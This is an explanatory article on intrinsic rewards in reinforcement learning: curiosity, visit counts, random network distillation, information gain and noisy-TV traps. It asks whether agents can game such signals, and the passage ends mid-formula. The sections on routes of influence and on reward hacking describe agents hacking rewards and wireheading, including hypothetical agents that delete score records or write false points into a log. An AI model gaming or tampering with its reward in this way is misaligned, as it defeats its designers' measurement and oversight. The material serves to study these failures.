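# Can an agent game its own intrinsic reward? The stability of curiosity, competence and self-scored signals

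## What an intrinsic reward is and how an agent can influence it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In most applications the reward comes from the task, such as the points in a video game or a check that a mathematics answer is correct. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own learning algorithm instead. It may measure how far an observation differed from the agent's prediction, how rarely the agent has visited a place, how fast a skill is improving, or how confident a language model is in the text it has just produced.

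Designers add such signals because task rewards are often rare. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the example of a maze with a reward only at the exit, so an agent that wanders at random gets almost no guidance. A bonus for unfamiliar corridors gives the agent something to learn from before it reaches the exit. But the agent's behaviour helps determine what the algorithm measures, and training reinforces whatever raises that measurement. There may be easier ways to raise it than the exploration or good writing the designer wanted.

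### The learning loop and the combined reward

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (in a maze, roughly where it is and what it can see) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which is now usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this loop with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random and gradually learns a sensible rule, because sensible choices lead to more reward.

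The agent maximises the return, a sum over all future rewards in which later ones weigh less:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another of the same size counts for about 35% as much. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards, so a small intrinsic reward that continues forever can be worth more than a larger, one-time reward for the task. At γ = 0.9, an intrinsic reward of 0.2 at every step adds up to 2, which is twice the value of a single task reward of 1 on the next step.

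Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, draw the line between the two kinds of reward by asking who may change them. The designer of a learning algorithm has to take the extrinsic reward as it stands. The intrinsic reward is part of the algorithm, so the designer can define it freely, and the agent then optimises it with the same machinery. Some systems use it as the only reward. More often it is a bonus:

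r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

The coefficient β sets the weight of the bonus. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practitioners typically fix β and tune it by hand, although its value can strongly affect learning. If the bonus doesn't fade, the policy that maximizes the sum of the task reward and the bonus may not be the best one for the task, a bias that *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

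The division between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards is less sharp than it looks in the formula. In the standard diagram, the "critic", the component that turns states into reward signals, is part of the agent's environment. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an animal's critic is part of its nervous system, so all its reward signals arise inside the animal, including those triggered by a pat on the head. He concludes that rewards lie on a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic. In software, whether a reward counts as extrinsic or intrinsic usually depends on which program computes it.

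Another difference, more relevant to gaming, is whether the reward depends on the agent's earlier experience. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) defines an extrinsic reward as a fixed function that does not depend on this experience. Novelty and surprise do depend on it because, as Barto notes, they are relative to what the agent has already learned. The agent's actions therefore shape its history, which is one of the inputs to the reward.

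### A language model as an agent

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) fits this into the loop by treating the question plus the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Adding that token to the text gives the new state, with no randomness in that step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 make an answer with probability 0.2.

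A rollout is one complete answer. Lambert explains that training usually scores the finished answer rather than each token, so implementations tend to treat the answer as a single action and apply no discounting (γ = 1).

A widely used training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

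advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the formula with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The algorithm then applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. This makes tokens more probable in answers with a positive advantage and less probable in answers with a negative one. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

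The update for an answer thus depends only on how far it lies from the group's mean, a limitation that *LamPO* (2026) criticises. When all the answers in a group score the same, the model learns nothing from them. When they score almost the same, the division magnifies the gap. With rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, the best answer gets an advantage of about 1.4, more than a correct answer got in the previous example. A quirk of style that changes an intrinsic reward by 0.01 can therefore affect the update as much as whether the answer is correct.

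### Entropy, perplexity and the KL penalty

Many of the rewards for language models come from the model's own probabilities. For example, suppose a model can write only four tokens, A, B, C and D, and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The surprise of a token is −log₂ of its probability, so A has a surprise of 1 bit, B has 2 bits, and C and D have 3 bits each.

Entropy is the average surprise, with each token weighted by its probability:

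H(p) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

The entropy here is 1.75 bits. The maximum for four tokens is 2 bits, when all are equally likely, and the minimum is 0, when one is certain. Low entropy means high confidence, whether or not the answer is true. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, note that an agent whose reward is the surprise of each observation should expect a reward exactly equal to the entropy of its forecast. For a fair coin, that is one bit per toss, however many tosses the agent has already seen.

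The perplexity of a text is 2 raised to the power of its average surprise per token, in bits. The tokens of the text "AD" have surprises of 1 and 3 bits, which average 2, so its perplexity is 4. This means that, per token, the text is as surprising as a draw from four equally likely options. The text "AA" has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity depends as much on the model that scores the text as on the text itself.

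The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one distribution has moved from another. In language-model training it usually compares the current policy π with a reference policy π_ref, often the same model as it was before this stage of training:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(x) · log₂ [π(x) / π_ref(x)]

The KL penalty subtracts this quantity, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. Suppose the reference is the four-token model above. A policy that has learned to write only A has a KL of 1 bit, and one that writes only D has a KL of 3 bits. With λ = 0.1, they lose 0.1 and 0.3 points of reward. Both policies have zero entropy, but the second penalty is three times as large because, as Lambert explains, this form of KL is large when a policy puts probability where the reference model puts little. The penalty does much less to stop a model from becoming certain of outputs that were already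 likely. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to prevent reward hacking and adds that the developers of some recent models leave it out.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Suppose a designer wants an agent to write rich descriptions of photographs, and gives it one point for each distinct word. This works fairly well for comparing ordinary descriptions. "A dog on a beach" earns 4 points, and a fuller description that includes the weather, the tide and the dog's breed earns more. But suppose the agent is then trained to maximise its score within a 100-word limit. Repeated words earn nothing, so it drops articles, then sentences, and ends up writing a list such as "dog, beach, walnut, treaty, seventeen". A careful paragraph might earn 65 points, while the list earns 100. The number of distinct words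 is no longer a fair measure of how rich a description is once the agent writes to increase that number. This is an example of Goodhart's law.

This reward is stable in the sense that the same description earns the same points on the first day of training and on the last. Researchers call such a reward stationary, but many curiosity rewards change over time. According to *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020), exploration bonuses start high and typically fall as experience accumulates, so the learner's objective keeps changing. Creus Castanyer and Romoff (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, say that this makes several common bonuses hard to optimise. The fall is deliberate, though. Ady and colleagues explain that a decaying bonus should encourage visits to a state only until the agent has enough samples of it.

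"Stable" can also describe the training run. A run is stable if the policy settles and its performance stops swinging or decaying. The agent in the example could meet this definition by settling on word lists. A reward that changes during training makes settling harder, but a fixed reward doesn't guarantee it, since too large a learning step can destabilize a run on any reward.

The sense of stability that matters most for gaming is whether the reward still tracks its purpose after the agent has optimised it. The word-count reward is stationary and training on it could converge, but it fails completely in this sense. The training curve wouldn't reveal the failure, because reward can rise in the same way whether the descriptions are getting richer or turning into lists. Fixing one kind of instability may not fix another. For example, Creus Castanyer and Romoff propose including the statistics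 behind the agent's bonus, such as its visit counts, in the state it sees, so that the reward becomes a fixed function of what the agent observes. This makes the bonus easier to optimise, which doesn't help if the bonus measures the wrong thing.

### Routes of influence

An agent ordinarily raises its intrinsic reward by reaching states that score well, as its designers intend. For example, a robot with a bonus for unvisited rooms visits them. Even without any trickery, the behaviour with the highest intrinsic reward need not yield the most informative experience available, as Viteri and colleagues prove.

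An agent can also produce the observations that the algorithm scores. The usual example is the noisy TV, a screen of endless static that keeps an agent watching if it is rewarded for prediction error. Hou and colleagues distinguish a TV that is already on from one that the agent can switch on by remote control, which lets it generate surprising observations without having to search for them.

An agent can also influence its reward more slowly, through the data it collects. Curiosity rewards generally rely on a model that learns while the agent explores. The method of Hou and colleagues, for instance, refits its predictive model at regular intervals on the agent's stored experience. The agent's policy therefore determines which parts of the world the model learns about. If the agent avoids an easily learned corridor, the model's errors there stay high, and so does the reward for going there.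 The agent benefits from this influence only after the model's next update, so a training method that heavily discounts future rewards, or counts only those in the current episode, reinforces it only weakly.

A language model can influence its intrinsic reward most directly by writing the text that the algorithm scores. As in the word lists, the text is both the agent's action and the thing measured, and the score is never checked against the outside world. When the score comes from the model's own probabilities, or the model grades its own answers, training changes how the model scores text as well as the text it writes.

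Last, the agent may change the score directly. If the word-counting agent can edit files, it can delete the record of words already used, so that every "the" counts as new, or it can enter a million points in the log. The standard theory assumes that the agent cannot alter how its reward is calculated, but in practice the software has to enforce this. An agent that can only move through a maze cannot open a log file, but one that runs commands on the computer that trains it may be able to.

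### Reward hacking and wireheading

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the designer meant the reward to encourage. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes the true reward, which nobody can compute directly, from the proxy that stands in for it during training. In these terms, the agent hacks the reward when the proxy goes up and the true reward does not. Wireheading is reward hacking in which the agent controls the measurement or the score itself. The name comes from science fiction, where wireheads stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through an implanted wire.

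The agent that writes word lists is hacking its reward, and the counter works as designed. The agent that deletes the record of used words is wireheading. An agent that watches television static is also hacking its reward, since the prediction errors are real and the algorithm computes them correctly. The two problems need different remedies. A better measure of description quality would stop the word lists, but it wouldn't stop an agent that can overwrite the result. Locking the log file would prevent that tampering but leave the agent free to write lists.

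Neither word implies that the agent intends to cheat. The update rule makes behavior that scored above average more probable, so an agent that stumbles on a way to alter its score will repeat it.

With intrinsic rewards, the two can be hard to tell apart because the measuring instrument is often part of the learner. An agent that steers its predictor's training data affects the measurement without changing the score directly. A language model whose reward is its own confidence is even harder to classify, because each update that makes an answer more probable also raises the model's confidence in it next time. Whether that counts as controlling the measurement depends on where one draws the agent's boundary, which Barto found hard to place.

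## How curiosity rewards are computed and why they change during training

A curiosity reward should fall as the agent learns, whether or not the agent is exploiting it. Definitions of curiosity reward differ in what makes the reward fall, how quickly it falls and whether it ever reaches zero.

### Prediction error

The oldest approach gives the agent a model that predicts its next observation and rewards the agent in proportion to the model's error. Schmidhuber (2010) dates a system of this kind to 1990. The model trains on whatever the agent sees, so its errors shrink in places the agent visits often and stay large elsewhere.

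A lot depends on what the model has to predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Predicting the pixels of every leaf is close to impossible, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching something that doesn't affect it. Their method predicts features instead, a short list of numbers that a neural network φ computes from the image:

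r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) stands for the features of the next state. A second network, the forward model, predicts these features from the current features and the action, and φ̂(s′) is its prediction. The formula sums the squared errors across all features and multiplies the total by a scaling constant.

φ learns its features from a separate task called inverse dynamics, which is to predict the action the agent took between two successive states. Leaves don't help identify the action, so this training doesn't push φ to represent them. But φ may also leave out things that matter, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) warn in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. For example, Pathak and colleagues want the features to include a vehicle driven by someone else, because it can hit the agent, but the vehicle may reveal little about the agent's last action.

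### Random network distillation

A prediction error can be large for reasons that have nothing to do with novelty. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four causes: too little training data, randomness in the thing to be predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first makes the error useful as an exploration bonus. To remove the second and third causes, they replace the task of predicting the future with an arbitrary one that has a definite answer:

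r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor f̂ learns to copy its output on the observations x the agent has collected. The outputs of f are arbitrary, but f̂ should copy them well for familiar observations and badly for new ones. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits, training the predictor mostly on zeros and adding varying numbers of another digit. Its error on unseen examples of that digit was smaller when it had trained on more of them. In this test, ordinary training did not generalise so well that f̂ copied f everywhere. Burda and colleagues had considered the objection that a good enough predictor would do this, which would remove the bonus even for unseen places.

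However, nobody chose the rate at which the reward falls. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) points out that it depends on the details of the predictor's training. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) adds that the reward is uneven across states before the agent has seen any of them, and inconsistent again after many updates.

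Fang and colleagues draw a new random target at each visit to a state, from a normal distribution with a fixed mean and variance σ². The best predictor is then the average of the draws so far, and after n visits the expected squared distance between that average and the true mean is σ²/n. The reward is this squared distance, so it should fall to a tenth of its first value after ten visits. A real network only approximates the average, and its training error still adds to the reward.

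### Visit counts and pseudo-counts

In a small maze, the agent can count its visits to each state. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s, the usual bonus is 1/√N(s), which falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows.

Counting fails when the states are images, because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derive a pseudo-count from a density model, which assigns a probability to each image. Let ρ be the probability of an image now, and ρ′ its probability after the model has trained on that image once more. The pseudo-count is

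N̂ = ρ · (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing an image once more raises the model's probability for it from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count is 8.9. If the probability rises to 0.20 instead, the pseudo-count is 0.8, because a model already trained on many such images would have changed less. Similar images share counts, so an image the agent has never seen can already have a count above zero. With this bonus, an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that rarely awards points, learned to reach 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. Most earlier agents scored close to zero.

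The 1/√N bonus has a theoretical guarantee of near-optimal behaviour, which a faster decay can lose. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus bounded by a multiple of 1/N can have this guarantee, even in a world small enough for the agent to count its visits to each state. The idealised bonus of Fang and colleagues falls as 1/n, so by this standard it stops encouraging exploration too soon. Their evidence for it comes from experiments in larger environments, where exact counting isn't available anyway.

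### Information gain, disagreement and progress

Other definitions try to measure learning itself. For information gain, the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the world, with parameters θ, and the reward is the KL divergence between its beliefs after and before an observation:

r = KL( p(θ | history, action, s′) ‖ p(θ | history) )

When nothing is left to learn, observations no longer change the agent's beliefs and the reward goes to zero. Calculating the change in beliefs exactly is infeasible for large models. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates it with a network in which every weight has a mean and a variance, and measures how far an update moves these means and variances.

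Disagreement between models is a substitute that takes less computation. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) trains five forward models from different starting weights and on different samples of the agent's data. The reward is the variance of their predictions. It doesn't depend on what happens next, so the agent can compute it before acting. The reward shrinks as the models learn from the same experience and converge on the same prediction.

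Learning progress is the drop in prediction error from one update to the next:

r = eₙ − eₙ₊₁

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) used a learning-progress reward based on the change over time in the estimated reliability of the agent's predictions. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to this work and to later work by Kaplan and Oudeyer. Schmidhuber's closely related measure, compression progress, is the drop in the total number of bits needed to describe the model and encode the agent's whole history with it. A model that predicts better only because it has grown can therefore show learning progress without any compression progress.

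The three measures overlap. Houthooft and colleagues show that, if the agent's beliefs were exact, compression progress would equal information gain with the two distributions in the KL divergence swapped, and they found no significant difference between the two versions in experiments. But measuring progress takes more computation than measuring error, because the algorithm must compare the model before and after learning. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible way to measure progress, which helps explain why the large experiments of that period used prediction error.

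### Three boxes, scored seven ways

Suppose an agent can open three boxes, each containing a lamp. In the familiar box, the lamp is always lit, and the agent has opened the box many times. In the learnable box, the lamp is also always lit, but the agent has never opened the box. In the random box, a coin toss decides whether the lamp is lit, and the agent has seen many tosses. For each box, the agent starts with three equally likely hypotheses: always lit, always dark, and coin toss.

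| Reward | Familiar, 100th opening | Learnable, 1st opening | Learnable, 10th opening | Random, 100th opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Random network distillation | near 0 | high | lower | near 0 |
| Visit count, 1/√N | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Variance of five models | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
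| Learning progress | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bits saved on the latest lamp | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent first gives the learnable box a 1/2 chance of being lit, so the squared error is 0.25. Seeing the lamp lit changes the agent's probabilities for "always lit", "always dark" and "coin toss" from 1/3 each to 2/3, 0 and 1/3. The predicted chance rises to 5/6 and the squared error falls to 0.03, a progress of 0.22. The change in beliefs has a KL divergence of 0.67 bits. Encoding the lit lamp would have taken 1 bit before the update and takes 0.26 bits after it, a saving of 0.74 bits. This last row leaves out the size of the model. For the disagreement row, the five untrained models predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

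Only the prediction-error reward stays high for the random box, and it is as large on the hundredth opening as for something completely new. The count bonus has a milder fault, since it is still 0.32 for the learnable box when there is almost nothing left to learn. The random box is also worth exploring at first. If the lamp is lit on the first opening and dark on the second, the second opening rules out both fixed hypotheses and yields 1.58 bits, more than any opening of the learnable box. An agent rewarded for information gain therefore receives a reward for finding out that something is unpredictable, but none for observing it after that.

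Some of these measures look better in this example than they are, because a lamp has only two states. If the random box held a screen of static, every picture would be new, so no picture's count would ever rise above one (see the next section).

### Moving predictors and moving features

The learnable box loses its reward between the first and tenth openings, although the box hasn't changed and the agent hasn't gamed the reward. Burda and colleagues identify two reasons for such changes in a prediction-error reward in their large-scale study. The forward model learns, as intended, and the features may also change as a side effect. If training doubles every feature value and the forward model adjusts so that its predictions double too, a prediction that is equally bad relative to the size of the features earns four times the reward, because the formula squares the error. Places where nothing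 is new would then appear more novel to the agent.

Burda and colleagues wanted features that are stable, compact (few numbers and little irrelevant detail) and sufficient (nothing important missing). None of their four candidates clearly had all three properties:

| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random network, frozen | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
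| Inverse dynamics | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes |

A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. In the experiments, raw pixels did badly everywhere, and the autoencoder did fairly well but was somewhat unstable. Frozen random features did surprisingly well, partly, according to Burda and colleagues, because the features give the forward model a fixed target. Learned features had an advantage in unfamiliar settings. After training on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, agents with random features and agents with inverse-dynamics features both benefited from their experience on another daytime level, but only those with inverse-dynamics features benefited on a night-time level with different colours.

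Later designs still train the features but limit the damage. In *BYOL-Explore* (2022), the world model predicts an older copy of its own features. It beat both random network distillation and the inverse-dynamics method on the ten hardest Atari exploration games. *InDRiVE* (2025), which trains simulated cars without a task reward, computes disagreement on a world model's features but prevents the ensemble's training from changing those features.

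### Normalisation

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues also rescaled nearly everything to make training steadier. They ran a random agent for 10,000 steps and used the mean and standard deviation of its observations to normalise all later ones. They divided each reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted sum of rewards. They standardised the advantages in each batch, as GRPO does within each group. When they combined curiosity with a task reward, they normalised the features too. They typically collected data from 128 copies of the environment at once, and found that more copies made training much more stable.

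Dividing by a running standard deviation can keep rewards the same size even as errors shrink. Suppose new rooms give an error of 0.9 and old rooms 0.1 early in training, then 0.009 and 0.001 much later. If the agent meets both kinds of room in the same proportions and the running estimate keeps up, the policy receives the same rewards in both periods. Houthooft and colleagues deliberately do something similar, dividing each information gain by an average of recent typical values to emphasise relative differences once the raw gains approach zero. *InDRiVE* also subtracts a running mean, so an observation of below-average novelty earns a negative reward.

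Normalisation thus removes much of the fading that was supposed to make the task reward the main influence on behaviour again. It can also magnify whatever error remains once the agent has learned everything else, including error that learning cannot remove.

### Agents with nothing but curiosity

The 54 environments in the 2018 study were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of *Pong* and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments the agents received no task reward, and Burda and colleagues used the game score only to evaluate them. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal information about the task. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent can learn to score well from a reward of 1 for every step it survives.

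Agents with inverse-dynamics features collected more game points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. An appendix gives figures of about 71% and 67% for most of the training period. *Breakout* shows how an agent can collect points without being rewarded for them. Hitting bricks earns points and leaves an increasingly complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the original wall, which the agent has seen many times, so the agent has a reason to stay alive.

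Beating a random agent is a low bar, and in a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity matches the score so often because game designers lead players from one novelty to the next. The high scores are therefore evidence about how people design games as much as about the reward. In *Pong*, the agents' rallies kept getting longer while their scores levelled off, which Burda and colleagues take as a sign that the agents were maximising bounces rather than points.

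### Detachment and abandoned goals

A falling bonus can pull the agent away before it has finished exploring. Suppose a maze forks into a western and an eastern corridor, and the agent gets a bonus of 1/√N on its Nth visit to a square. It explores the first 25 squares to the west, visiting each about 100 times, so their bonuses fall to about 0.1. Then a random turn takes it east, where every square still offers a bonus of 1, and training strengthens the habit of going east. The unexplored half of the western corridor also offers 1 per square, but it lies beyond 25 squares with small bonuses. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 that is 25 steps away is worth only about 0.07 at the fork. By the time the agent has used up the eastern bonus, further training may have overwritten what its network learned about getting through the western corridor. "Go-Explore: a New Approach for Hard-Exploration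 Problems" named this failure detachment. The paper's algorithm stores places it has reached and returns to them before exploring further.

Justesen and Risi (2018), in *Automated Curriculum Learning by Rewarding Temporally Rare Events*, observed a related failure in which the agent gave up a goal it had mastered. They replaced the score of a *Doom* maze with rewards for events such as moving and picking up items. The reward for each event was 1 divided by its average number of occurrences in recent episodes. The agent learned to reach the intended goal, a piece of armour that ended the episode when collected. Once it did this routinely, the reward for the armour fell to about 1, and late in training the agent began avoiding the armour to keep moving around the maze. Justesen and Risi suspected that the agent would return to the armour once collecting it became rare enough again, and might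 keep alternating. They trained only once on each maze, so this shows that the switch can happen but not how often it does.

Random network distillation can have a similar effect. Burda and colleagues found that agents playing *Montezuma's Revenge* without a task reward scored best while interacting with the game's objects. Once these interactions became repetitive, the agents had no incentive to continue, so their scores did not stay high.

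The agent's value estimates also lag behind changes in the reward. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* notes that the bonus for reaching a new area persists in the learned value of going there. An agent may keep returning after the bonus is gone, until enough poor visits have corrected the estimate. Burda and colleagues learned separate values for curiosity and for the game score, partly because only the curiosity reward changes over time. This let them use a different time horizon for each. But when both rewards stopped at the end of an episode, a single combined estimate did slightly better, which they had not expected.

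### Restoring a stationary objective

A standard policy chooses its action from the current state alone. Creus Castanyer and Romoff give the example of rewards that differ between odd and even time steps. If the state doesn't show which kind of step it is, the agent can't choose correctly, however long it trains. Visit counts create the same problem, because a square the agent has never visited can look identical to one whose bonus is used up. Their remedy is to add the bonus's statistics to the state so that the agent can tell the difference. These statistics are a map of visits for a count bonus, and the mean and variance for a bonus based on how improbable a state is under a normal distribution.

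In a maze where the goal was 75 coordinated actions away, three of their learning algorithms came close to the best possible result only with this addition. One of the three had a memory and could in principle have learned to count for itself. Results are more mixed on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent must choose correctly on every row to reach the goal. There they compared their method with an existing one that trains separate policies for exploring and for performing the task. A perfect run scores about 1. On the largest grid, with 30 rows, their best version, which used an algorithm called DQN, averaged 0.42, and its best competitor averaged 0.10. With the other two algorithms, the averages on that grid were below 0.1, and on some smaller grids the older method was clearly better.

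They also tested whether agents use the added map by giving trained agents a false one in which every square except one counted as visited. The agents headed for that square. Such a map should help against detachment, because it shows where the unexplored half of a corridor is. But because agents follow the map, anyone who can alter the counts can steer them.

The method suits bonuses with compact statistics. Prediction error and random network distillation depend on the changing weights of an entire neural network, which are much harder to include in the state. Creus Castanyer and Romoff identify those weights as a source of the problem, but demonstrate their method only on counts, state probabilities and a similar bonus that summarises past observations in a matrix.

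Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, propose instead to predict how much can still be learned from an object before spending effort on it. They model learning as a search for ever shorter programs that reproduce some data, with a growing budget of computing time. They prove that, in this model, the chance of another improvement falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments with three simple but universal computing systems support this. If the result carries over to exploring agents, an agent can reasonably leave an area where it has long stopped making progress, unlike a detached agent, which leaves an area where it was still making progress. Training an agent to make such predictions remains hard because each measurement of progress may require a full round of training, and some objects are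 no longer interesting by the time the agent has learned to identify them.

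## When an agent produces its own surprises

A prediction-error reward doesn't fade where the outcome is random. Burda and colleagues point out in their large-scale study that even with a perfect model, the agent's average surprise equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent seeks out the transitions with the highest entropy. They add that a model too weak for its task can cause the same problem, even in a world without randomness.

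Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, split the expected surprise into two parts:

expected surprise = information gain + entropy that would remain if the rules were known

When the agent first opens the random box from the previous section, it expects 1 bit of surprise. About 0.67 bits of this is information about which of the three hypotheses is true, and the other 0.33 bits is noise, because there is a 1/3 chance that a coin toss decides the lamp. On the hundredth opening, the agent still expects 1 bit, but all of it is noise. In a deterministic world there is no noise, so surprise equals information gain. This may help explain why prediction error does so well in Atari games, where little is random.

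### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues did not notice agents chasing noise in their game experiments, so they built a maze to provoke it. The agent starts in the first of nine rooms and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the last. It can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel.

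Learning slowed drastically with both frozen random features and inverse-dynamics features. Some runs eventually reached the goal consistently, but Burda and colleagues generally averaged three runs per curve, too few to show how often this happens.

The discount factor determines how strongly the television competes with the goal. Suppose the television has 32 equally likely channels, so each press yields 5 bits of surprise, and the weight β of the bonus is 0.01. Each press then adds 0.05 to the reward. With γ = 0.99, pressing forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, five times the value of the goal. With γ = 0.9, it is worth 0.5, and the agent would prefer a goal a few steps away. The television is therefore more of a threat to agents that plan far ahead, which are the agents that can find distant goals.

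### Why triggered noise gets through

Training the feature network φ on inverse dynamics encourages it to represent only what helps identify the agent's last action. If a television changes channel by itself, the change doesn't help identify that action, so φ can leave it out.

If the agent controls the channel, a new picture is good evidence that it pressed the button. To detect the change from the features alone, φ must give different pictures different features. The forward model then has to predict the features of a randomly chosen picture, which it can't do however long it trains. The filter therefore keeps noise that the agent can produce at will, although it removes noise that the agent can't affect.

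This failure isn't inevitable. If the button fills the screen with static, φ could represent all static the same way, and the forward model could learn to predict that representation. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) accordingly says only that these features may fail when noise depends on actions.

The problem also occurs in games without an added television. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Leaving and re-entering a maze moves the banks to new random places. In videos from earlier curiosity research, Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed that agents with inverse-dynamics features went in and out of mazes endlessly, dropping dynamite as they went. Both the bank positions and the explosion timing were unpredictable.

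The agents' game scores rose as they settled into this habit, because new banks sometimes appeared on top of the car. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues counted the maze pixels the car crossed and found that coverage fell sharply over the same period. A high game score is therefore weak evidence that a curious agent is exploring the game.

### Pictures that never repeat

Visit counts and random network distillation reduce the bonus for whatever the agent has seen before, whether or not it was predictable. This works for a television with 32 channels, since a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has seen a channel, falls to 0.1 for every channel after about 3,200 presses. If each press shows one of 50,000 photographs, the same decline takes about 5 million presses. If the screen shows static, the bonus may never decline, because even a black-and-white screen of 84 × 84 pixels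 has 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible pictures, and the agent will practically never see the same one twice.

An agent can still lose interest in static if its network generalises from one picture of it to the next, but this doesn't happen reliably. Jarrett and colleagues tested this in a small maze without a task reward. The agent saw only the squares near it, and four movable blocks stood between it and the far end. When the blocks drifted at random, agents using random network distillation still explored the whole maze. They did worse when a layer of random pixels covered a quarter of the frames, and much worse when the pixels appeared each time the agent did nothing, which let it make every frame noisy.

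Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a similar weakness in random network distillation. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, they added an action that replaced the next frame with grey photographs, and it trapped agents that used the method. They suggest that the method can escape a trap with few novel states but not one with many. Elmoznino and colleagues note that novelty and surprise share this fault, because a place with varied random observations reliably produces both.

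### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the prediction task but estimate how much of the error is noise. Their network has two outputs for each part of the next observation, an expected value ŝ′ and a variance σ̂². The intrinsic reward is the average over all parts of

r = (s′ − ŝ′)² − η · σ̂²

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. Nobody labels errors as noise for the network. It learns the variance from its own errors by minimising

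loss = (s′ − ŝ′)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) · log σ̂²

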